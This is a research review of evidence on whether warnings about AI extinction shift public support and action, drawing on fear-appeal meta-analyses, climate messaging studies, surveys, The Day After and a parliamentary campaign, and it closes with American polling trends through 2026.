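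The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to 0.5) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second (about −0.6 to 0.8). Hackenburg and colleagues rightly describe this as no evidence of a correlation, since so few data points can't rule one out. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so chance errors in the estimates push the correlation towards zero. The poor performance of the factual approach is stronger evidence than the correlations.

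People's opinions may still affect whether they act, because the correlations compare messages, not people. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, and increased support mostly among people who didn't. Persuading sceptics and getting sympathisers to act therefore appear to be separate achievements. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation of AI, so there may be many sympathisers who have not yet acted.

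An extinction warning could therefore leave average support for AI regulation unchanged and still prompt people who were already worried to sign a petition. It could also persuade doubters that regulation is a good idea without getting any of them to act. Roniger's experiment would have missed the first effect because she measured only opinions and intentions. The petition is a strength of Social Change Lab's trial because it measures action, although an index that combines signatures with stated willingness would hide a difference between the two.

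The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were paid to take part and had a persuasive partner asking them to sign a petition, unlike someone who scrolls past a headline about extinction. Signing also takes very little effort. When the researchers asked people to click a screen up to 100 times to raise money, the conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and that effect depended largely on a single petition about child poverty. Marching or changing one's vote takes more effort than signing or clicking, and PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026.

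## Whether dire messages make people give up

A small turnout at a protest about AI extinction could mean that people doubt the danger, had other plans, or believe that AI will probably kill everyone and that marching won't change it. Critics of dire messages worry most about the last group, but attendance figures don't show how many people stayed away for that reason.

### Fatalism and what resembles it

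Several states of mind look like fatalism from the outside because they also lead people to do nothing.

People in denial think there is little danger, while fatalists fully accept the danger but think nothing can avert it. Campaigners who present stronger evidence that AI is dangerous might therefore reduce denial, but they would not reduce fatalism and could make it worse.

Despair is a feeling, and it can exist without fatalism. Someone can feel hopeless about AI and still campaign out of duty. A fatalist can also be cheerful, for example after deciding to enjoy the time that is left.

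People who have a reason for thinking action is useless usually have a particular action in mind. For example, someone might oppose an American law on AI training because they expect companies to move the work abroad, but support a treaty that also covers the countries where the work would go. A fatalist would reject the treaty too. The person who opposes only the law may be wrong about it, but evidence that it would work could change their mind.

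A simple calculation shows how a message can raise alarm and still weaken the case for acting:

perceived benefit of action = perceived risk × share of the risk that action could remove

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and that good policy could halve it. The benefit of acting is then 2.5 percentage points. An article then persuades the reader that the risk is 20%, but also that companies and countries are locked in a race, so policy could remove only 10% of it. The benefit of acting is now 2 percentage points, a fifth less than before, even though the perceived risk has quadrupled. The benefit would have risen only if the reader still thought policy could remove more than 12.5% of the risk.

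This reader has made no mistake and is not a fatalist. With a world population of eight billion, the expected number of deaths prevented has fallen from 200 million to 160 million. Hardly anyone who would support a safety rule at the first number would reject it at the second. This kind of reasoning would make someone give up on policy only if the share of the risk that action could remove fell almost to zero.

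People deciding whether to march also have to consider how likely their own presence is to affect what the government does, and that chance is tiny whatever they have read. Someone can therefore think a treaty would work very well and still stay home. This is a common problem for political movements and doesn't require fatalism about AI.

### When fear leads to action

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into doing something. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte published an influential theory of such messages, the extended parallel process model. It describes two judgments people make when they encounter a fear appeal.

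People who hear a dire message first judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, which has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer (high response efficacy) but doubt that they could quit (low self-efficacy).

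People who see a serious threat try to control the danger if they believe they can do something effective about it, and try to control their fear if they don't. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives looking for information and deciding to get vaccinated as examples of controlling the danger, and avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the threat as examples of controlling fear.

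For AI policy, response efficacy is the belief that a licensing law or treaty would reduce the danger. Self-efficacy is harder to apply, since no individual can pass a law. The nearest equivalent is collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can get the government to pass one. Roniger found that readers supported regulation more when they thought it would be effective, which fits the theory, though the finding was only a correlation.

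Witte's theory does not exactly predict fatalism, because most of the ways of controlling fear are closer to denial. People who play down a threat no longer fully believe in it, while a fatalist may believe in it completely and talk about it all the time. If a frightening article about AI made readers think the danger was small, the theory could explain it, but the article would not have made them fatalistic.

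The claim that fear appeals need to offer a remedy can mean that appeals without one work less well, or that they backfire, leaving people less willing to act than if they had never seen them. Only the second meaning would justify telling campaigners to avoid talking about extinction whenever they have no solution to offer.

### Six decades of fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a relatively frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the more frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction, with an effect size of d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This means the average person who received the more frightening message was closer to what it recommended than about 61% of the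 comparison group.

Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that did not. This supports the weak version of the claim but counts against the strong one, because messages without such a statement still had a positive effect on average.

Studies with and without efficacy statements may also differ in other ways, so comparisons within a single study are more informative. Wong and Cappella, with about 278 people in each comparison, found that a threat had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). A much smaller study by Self and Rogers found a negative effect when efficacy was low (−0.55) and a positive one when it was high (0.64). But in Wurtele and Maddux's experiment on exercise, the threat worked slightly better without an efficacy message (1.42) than with messages about both kinds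 of efficacy (1.22).

If too much fear makes people shut down, very frightening messages should do worse than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with 21 samples from studies that had at least three levels of fear. The difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They concluded that extra fear brings no benefit but does no harm. The claim that it does no harm is too confident, because the interval includes a harmful effect larger than the average benefit of fear appeals.

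They also wrote that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. That claim describes average effects across large groups of studies, such as all those without efficacy statements, and the results within those groups vary a lot. The published figures imply that true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.45 around the average of 0.29. If they follow a bell curve, about a quarter are below zero. Some of that variation probably comes from flaws in small studies, but the meta-analysis can't rule out that a particular message backfires with a particular audience.

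Publication bias could also have inflated the average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of it, and effects were no larger in small studies than in large ones. This is reassuring, although reviewers once said much the same about research on death reminders.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) reached a less favourable conclusion by using far stricter criteria. It included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Each factor changed behaviour only when the other was high (d = 0.31 for threat, d = 0.71 for efficacy). Six studies are a weak basis for a general rule, but they tested the theory much more directly than most of the 248 samples did.

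The two meta-analyses are easier to reconcile if we separate opinions from behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged effects on both, but also analysed them separately. In the separate analyses, messages that stressed only the severity of a danger improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.42). This suggests that an article that describes only the horror of extinction might change people's opinions without changing their behaviour.

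In vaccination research, too, few studies measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than those who saw one without the fear appeal.

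Extinction messages are about death, and mentioning death may make a fear appeal less persuasive at first. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, the average effect was 0.16 for messages that used the word "death" and 0.34 for those that did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated the two effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlap, but the overlap is slight, and an ordinary test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.02. The difference could still be due to chance, given how many comparisons Tannenbaum and colleagues made, and messages that mentioned death still had a positive effect on average.

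It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. Most of the studies concerned health or safety, where people can remove much of their own risk by getting a vaccine or wearing a seat belt, which they can't do for human extinction. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.45).

### Dire messages and a just world

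Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person can do little about it and most remedies require government action. In a well-known pair of experiments, reported in *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) found that dire messages could make people doubt climate change. They proposed that many people believe the world is fair and orderly, that a catastrophe that harms innocent people threatens this belief, and that people can protect the belief by deciding the catastrophe isn't real.

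*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a first experiment in which 97 students rated statements such as "people get what they deserve". They then read a news article that began with facts about global warming. For half of them it ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the rest with possible solutions, such as new technology to reduce emissions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the article reduced scepticism about climate change when it ended with solutions and increased it when it ended with apocalyptic consequences.

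The second experiment tried to change the belief itself. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences that said either that justice always prevails or that it often doesn't. Those given the sentences about justice prevailing were 29% more sceptical about climate change.

If these results are right, they show denial rather than fatalism, since the people affected became less convinced of the danger. They would also clearly show distorted judgment, because unscrambling a sentence about justice gives people no information about the climate. An article describing AI killing everyone, including every child, would threaten belief in a just world at least as much as a dire climate message does.

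But both experiments were too small to support that conclusion. With about 22 people per group, the second could reliably detect only effects of 0.84 standard deviations or more. The first was larger, but its main claim is that the message's effect depended on students' beliefs, and detecting that kind of difference takes a far larger sample.

Feinberg and Willer later accepted this criticism. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), they and two other researchers called the original studies underpowered and noted that public opinion had shifted since. They proposed repeating the work with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many as in the two originals combined, but the paper contains no results.

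*Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues) repeated an experiment in which a threatening message had made young people more worried about climate change and more willing to become activists. The second time, the message had neither effect, but there was also no sign that it made people give up.

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Feinberg and Willer, tested climate messages on a larger scale in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026). Their five replication studies, with 3,216 people, found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies are persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. When a gloomy message fails to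 produce action, its gloominess may not be the reason, because other kinds of messages usually fail too.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

The climate test in 63 countries is the best evidence on whether gloomy messages discourage effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* describes the style of the test's negative message as "doom and gloom." Participants read that climate change was happening faster than scientists expected and would do much more harm, and that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas had barely begun to understand the danger.

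This message raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, but it was also one of the messages that reduced effort on the tree-planting task. The researchers suggest helplessness as one possibility, since planting a few trees may seem futile against such a large problem. Helplessness could also explain why people were more willing to do something easy but put less effort into something hard.

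The post people agreed to share makes this less convincing. It said that giving up meat and dairy for two of three daily meals could cut food-related emissions by 60%, and called this an "easy way" to fight climate change. Someone who had concluded that nothing could help would have little reason to recommend a remedy to their friends, though sharing takes so little effort that people may not have thought about it much.

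The time the messages took is a simpler explanation. Each page of 60 numbers that people checked paid for one tree, up to eight trees. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, so people may just have wanted to finish the survey. Three other messages also reduced planting, including two that took time but were not gloomy. One asked people to write an encouraging letter to a child who would read it in the future, and the other invited them to join others in cutting emissions.

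When the researchers adjusted for the time people spent on each message, some of the negative effects remained, and five of the other messages now appeared to increase planting. That analysis is weaker than the main experiment because the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people took. People who read slowly may also be more conscientious, and so more willing to plant trees. Giving the control group a text that takes equally long to read would be better.

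The gloomy message did not lower average support for climate policy, but it did lower support among people who started with little or moderate belief in climate change. They may have reacted as Witte's theory predicts, or they may simply have disliked a text that seemed to exaggerate something they doubted. They probably didn't resign themselves to the catastrophe, since they would have to believe in it first. For AI, this suggests that warnings of extinction may be riskiest with people who don't yet take the danger seriously.

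### Showing people that action can work

If frightened people fail to act because they doubt they can make a difference, telling them about successful campaigns should help. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. The actions they measured are closer to AI policy than tree planting is, because they included political acts such as writing to a member of Congress, and the researchers delivered those letters. They also asked people to commit to joining groups, attending demonstrations and supporting candidates who focus on climate change.

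The most consistently effective approach emphasized both that people can achieve change together and that taking part is emotionally rewarding. People read about the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign that had helped advance a major American law, and learned that acting with others could make them happier. They then wrote about experiences of this kind. The approach increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, which is large compared with the effects of most climate messages on attitudes.

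This fits the theory but doesn't prove that efficacy was responsible, because the same people also read about the emotional rewards. The promise of happiness and new friends might have been enough on its own. Testing each part separately would show which ones campaigners need.

Another of the most effective approaches was to describe pollution tainting America's sacred landscapes and urge people to fight it "before it is too late". This had positive effects even among Republicans. A message can apparently stress loss and urgency and still move people to act, at least when it also tells them there is something to fight for.

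An AI campaign could copy the successful approach only if it had successes to describe. Campaigners on extinction risk have far fewer victories than climate campaigners, who can point to specific laws. They could use examples from other fields, such as the agreement that protected the ozone layer, but readers might reasonably doubt that AI is a similar problem. Exaggerating their success would strengthen people's belief that action can work, but by misleading them.

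### People who expect the world to end

Many people already expect the world to end, so researchers can study whether those people are less willing to prevent disasters. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, developed a questionnaire about such beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. They then used it in a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans that covered Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. That share may not apply to the whole country, because the researchers deliberately recruited a religiously diverse sample.

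The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come |
| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it |
| Theogenic causality | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it |
| Personal control | How much influence one has over it |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be good or bad |

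Each participant then considered one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the technological risks included unregulated AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending a huge part of the national budget or imposing martial law.

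People in the survey who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more likely to support extreme action. A simple theory of fatalism predicts instead that they would see no point in preventing anything. According to UC Irvine, where Billet works, people who expected a near end caused by humans saw greater risk and supported more extreme action, as did people who felt they had some personal control over the end.

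People who expected God or another supernatural force to end the world were less willing to support extreme action. This comes closest to fatalism, since laws can't stop a supernatural force. But they may also think the end will be good, as many evangelicals and Muslims in the survey did, in which case they welcome it rather than feel resigned to it.

People who saw the end as good, though, tolerated more risk but also supported extreme action more, which is puzzling. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who think their actions matter and expect a utopia afterwards can bear to think about threats that distress others. That might explain why they tolerated more risk, but it does little to explain why they would want martial law to prevent the threat.

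All of these findings are correlations. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of risk people considered, but not what they believed about the end of the world. Believing that humans will soon destroy the world could make people want drastic measures, or people who already worried about AI and nuclear war might have come to that belief because of their worries. A general tendency to choose dramatic answers would also produce the pattern. The researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, which rules out some explanations, but a survey taken at one time can't show which belief came first.

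The survey therefore can't predict how an article about AI extinction would affect its readers. According to UC Irvine, Billet says dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle climate change. The survey did not test that claim, and its finding about people who expect the end soon suggests the opposite.

Support for extreme action is also a strange measure of good judgment. A careful moderate could think that AI is very dangerous and want strict safety tests, but still reject martial law. A fatalist might also reject it, for completely different reasons.

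### Measuring fatalism about AI

The main results of the AI message trials don't include a direct measure of fatalism. Hoes and Gilardi reported ratings of risk, and Social Change Lab reported an index of willingness to act. Roniger came closest by asking whether regulation would be effective, but a reader who thinks regulation would fail may still have faith in technical research. Other researchers found lower worldview defence after an apocalyptic video, but this doesn't measure fatalism either, since people can care less about defending their country and still want to prevent a catastrophe.

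A trial could measure fatalism by asking people for the chance of an AI catastrophe if governments do nothing more, and the chance if governments adopt the best policy available. Someone who answers 20% and then 18% thinks the policy would remove a tenth of the risk, while someone who answers 20% both times thinks it would remove none. Together, the two answers would show whether a message changed how much danger people see, how much they think policy would help, or both.

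People are bad at giving small probabilities, so the survey should also ask in ordinary words whether humanity could do anything to lower the risk. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, 7.6% said no. A trial would need about 565 people per group to reliably detect an increase of five percentage points from that level. The survey should ask separately whether people feel hopeless, because that measures despair. The 63-country study asked people how helpless and how hopeful they felt before and after the gloomy message. This is useful, but a person can feel helpless and still think governments could solve the problem.

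To test Witte's theory, researchers would need to vary the danger and the remedy independently. One group would read that AI could kill everyone and that a treaty could greatly reduce the risk. A second would read only the warning, a third would read about the treaty with a mild description of the danger, and a fourth would read only the mild description. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a gap of 0.22 between the two averages. If a remedy increases the effect of a frightening message by that much, the trial would need about 650 people per group, or 2,600 in all.

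The answers would still need to be interpreted carefully. If people who read only the warning lose faith in regulation, even though the article never mentions it, fear may have distorted their judgment. They may also have reasoned that any government would struggle to control a machine able to kill everyone. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking people for their reasons and by testing a second article about an equally deadly danger that is easy to control.

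## Talks, films, campaigns and opinion over time

In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid people to read a few paragraphs. Outside a survey, people might spend an evening at a lecture, watch a widely discussed film, or hear about AI in the news for months. They can also question the speaker, argue with friends and see politicians take sides. Studies of this kind of exposure could therefore find effects that a short text is too weak to produce. But these studies usually lack random assignment, and other events happen in the meantime, so it is harder to tell what changed people's minds.

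### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard talk of March 2026 was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

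*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers an event that about 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares could match the before-and-after answers of 89 of them. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
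| Median risk estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Mean risk estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Very or completely confident in their risk estimate | 17% | 28% |

The rise in the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would therefore count as moving from 50% to 70%. The mean rose by only about six points. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one, and the other 54 did not change their answer.

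The question about global priorities has a different problem, a ceiling effect. Agreement was already at 93% beforehand, so it could hardly rise, and the increase to 96% represents about two people. The change in strong agreement, of about 11 people, is more informative.

People who knew less about the subject changed their risk estimates more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Higher estimate | Same | Lower estimate | Mean change |
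|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers had more to learn, so their larger change is what we should expect if people were learning from the arguments. The groups started with similar estimates, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain why the better-informed moved less. But newcomers may also hold their opinions less firmly, which would make them easier for a confident speaker to sway. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might have decided that they had known only "a little" before, which would produce some of the pattern by itself. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

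The audience was also unusually concerned about extinction risk from AI. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, their median estimate was 5%. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 93% of this audience before the talk. The study therefore provides little evidence about how sceptics would respond. The matched sample also omits half of those who attended, some of whom may have left early because they were unimpressed.

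Demand effects are a particular concern here because participants had just spent an hour with a speaker whose opinion they knew, and then saw the same questions again. The survey was anonymous, which lessens this concern. Soares also helped run this study of his own talk, so he had a stake in the result.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift in risk estimates. This means the changes among the 35 people who revised their answers were 3,734 times as likely if each person had an 83% chance of going up as if each was equally likely to go up or down. The 83% is the share who actually went up, and choosing it to fit the answers makes the ratio as large as possible. More importantly, polite agreement with the speaker would produce the same upward shift as honest persuasion, so the ratio isn't evidence for one over the other.

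The survey had no questions about laws, treaties or what people planned to do. A higher risk estimate isn't a sign of fatalism, because the question was about the risk if nobody did much to restrain the companies.

Organisers of a popular talk could get much better evidence by giving out seats by lottery and surveying everyone who applied. Applicants who missed out would form a proper control group, though both groups would still consist of people who wanted to come. With 90 people in each group, the study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations.

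### Asking people how much they changed

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, used a weaker method in a pilot study of 100 Americans. Each person read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk, which took about three minutes on average. When Wilson then asked how the reading had affected them, about 80% said they had become more concerned about such risks, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation of AI.

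These figures are not comparable with the Harvard results, because Wilson measured people's opinions only once. People are bad at remembering what they thought before, and asking how a text affected them suggests that it should have. Twenty participants were also Wilson's friends and family. The Harvard researchers compared two sets of answers and found that only a third of people gave a higher estimate after a whole hour.

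Wilson also misreads Cohen's f, which in the pilot was 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for support for regulation. Wilson describes the first as a moderate impact on concern, but Cohen's f measures how far apart the averages for the four texts were, and would be zero if all four had been equally persuasive. With 25 people per text, chance alone would typically produce an f of about 0.18, so the pilot gives no good reason to think that any of the texts worked better than the others, and is useful mainly as a test of the materials.

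### The night of *The Day After*

The most closely studied case of mass exposure to a depiction of catastrophe is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, which the American network ABC broadcast on November 20, 1983. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would bring people to their cause, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared it would. A White House official warned that it would leave many viewers feeling hopeless.

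The film shows people who survive the attack, so it depicts a catastrophe rather than extinction. But it came out when scientists such as Carl Sagan were warning that nuclear war could end the human species, and the arguments about the film's effect closely resemble those about AI.

Dozens of researchers studied the audience. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed their work and found that people thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks. They also became more pessimistic about the aftermath of an attack, including their own survival, the food supply and the country's ability to rebuild. Some felt more worried or hopeless.

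Viewers' policy preferences did not change. Fiske cites 14 works that found no effect on nuclear policy preferences, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country. A study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had also found that anxiety rose but policy preferences stayed the same.

One reason may be that about 77% of Americans already supported the mutual freeze that campaigners wanted, which left limited room for an increase. The film also didn't address policy, so each side could draw its own lesson. Overpeck describes two politically active families interviewed on television. The one that favoured a freeze thought the film would push complacent people into action, while the one that favoured deterrence dismissed it as propaganda. President Ronald Reagan said that nuclear war would be horrible and that his policies were meant to prevent it.

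Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, found that the film may even have helped Reagan. They surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast that evening. Views on weapons and nuclear war stayed the same, but Reagan gained from what the researchers called a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

This looks like the result of the Bush experiments, in which students who had thought about death became more favourable to a sitting president. A simpler explanation is that Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, may have reassured viewers. In an ABC interview straight after the film, he said that American policy rested on the idea that nuclear war was unacceptable. The survey can't separate the effect of the interview from a reaction to thoughts of death, but the large replications make a reaction to thoughts of death less likely.

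### Did the film make people give up?

The studies disagree on fatalism. Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's belief that they could influence war and peace, or on how likely they thought nuclear war was. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, report changes in both. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found that people felt less able to make a difference and had less hope of surviving a nuclear war and less desire to survive one.

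Yet the same people were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This fits poorly with the theory that frightened people act only when they believe action will work. It shows that a message can make people more pessimistic about their own influence without weakening their intention to act.

Few of these intentions seem to have become political action. Fiske found no flood of protest to the government or the networks, and says people who contacted antinuclear groups mostly wanted information. Overpeck's account differs slightly, reporting that the White House switchboard took a day to count its calls. ABC received about 1,000 calls, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers. The panic that some psychiatrists had prepared for didn't occur either, and crisis hotlines stayed mostly quiet.

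Fiske's comparison of antinuclear activists with other people suggests why. The activists' opinions were only slightly stronger, but they thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens working together could prevent it, which set them apart. The film made its audience think about nuclear war more often for a few weeks but did not strengthen their belief that citizens could prevent it. The comparison shows only a correlation, since becoming an activist could also make someone think about the subject more and feel more capable.

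Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who had not watched the film but had been exposed to its publicity. A study that compared viewers with non-viewers would have missed these changes. A study that compared people who have read a famous book about AI extinction with people who have only heard the argument on the news would miss such changes too.

Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film had left him "greatly depressed", although Overpeck found no immediate effect on his foreign policy. A film that leaves average opinion unchanged could still matter if it changes the mind of someone in power.

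### Briefing members of parliament

ControlAI is an organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Since December 2024, its staff have met British politicians one at a time, explained the risk of extinction and asked them to sign a statement. By May 5, 2026, 125 had signed. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

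These figures come from an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza. About three full-time staff did most of the work and held more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5% signed after a meeting. More than 10,000 emails from the public produced only an estimated five to ten signatures.

Unlike members of a survey panel, politicians put their names to the statement in public, where opponents and journalists can hold them to it. Some went further in March 2026, when 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The House had not considered it when lgonza and a co-author published their evaluation.

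It is less clear that talk of extinction persuaded the signatories. The statement mentions extinction only by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk a global priority, which a signatory can accept without agreeing with them. The signatories also praise specialised AI, call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A politician who worries about cyberattacks but thinks extinction far-fetched could sign it. To isolate the effect of mentioning extinction, ControlAI would have to brief some politicians, chosen at random, only on national security.

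The 48.5% figure also covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation.

According to the evaluation, which compared the campaign with eight others, it was one of the fastest in recent British politics. That depends on who is counted, because ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. If about 46 of the signatories were MPs, it recruited roughly 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, also recruited about 35 a year, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, recruited 87 in its first year. ControlAI's record is still impressive, because those two campaigns started with familiar causes, while ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and an argument that few politicians had heard.

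The evaluators disclose that ControlAI staff helped found their group, that much of their data came from ControlAI, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. The campaign is better evidence that politicians will publicly support AI regulation when someone explains catastrophic risk to them than of why they do so.

### American opinion in late 2026

National polls measure opinion after years of such talk. In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and almost as many said this about protecting workers. People rated each aim separately and did not have to rank them.

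More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said AI was developing too fast, but the parties did not differ widely on human control. The gap on speed may partly reflect loyalty to President Trump, who has opposed a slowdown because of competition with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). If so, the speed of AI is starting to become a partisan issue, unlike most AI policy questions so far.

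*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. In every survey, more people were negative than positive about AI, even though the questions were very different. Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Those respondents did not necessarily expect this to happen, since even a 2% chance would be a sensible reason for concern.

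Roser left out polls of volunteers from online panels because they can give badly wrong figures for the whole population. Many of the experiments on AI messages used such panels. This matters less for an experiment, which compares randomly assigned groups within the panel, but the share of participants who support a policy isn't a reliable estimate of national support.

### Why trends can't isolate extinction talk

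The longest series, in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, tracks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
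| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when AI extinction first became a major news story. ChatGPT reached a mass audience in the same months, and many people saw for the first time what AI could do to their jobs or their children's homework, so the extinction warnings may not be what raised concern. If they were, it is unclear why concern then stayed level for three years while the warnings continued.

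The flat trend in concern doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect. If they raised concern by five points a year while people's growing experience of useful chatbots lowered it by five, the trend would be flat even though both effects were large. Causation could also run the other way, if editors publish more stories about extinction because their readers are already worried.

Other questions produce different trends over the same period, so reputable polls can be found to support a rise, a fall or no change. According to Gallup, attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Americans now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share who feel angry about AI rose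 from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Comparing polls from different organisations is riskier still. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. That is close to the 64% in September, but 16% of Pew's sample were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the September poll gave an opinion. Among those in Pew's sample who had an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", so the polls could also suggest that worry about speed has fallen by 11 points.

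Publication dates can also mislead. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) appeared in March 2026 but describes a June 2023 survey of 402 people, some of whom had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. The difference between that headline and the September 2026 polls is therefore not evidence that Americans became much more afraid within six months.

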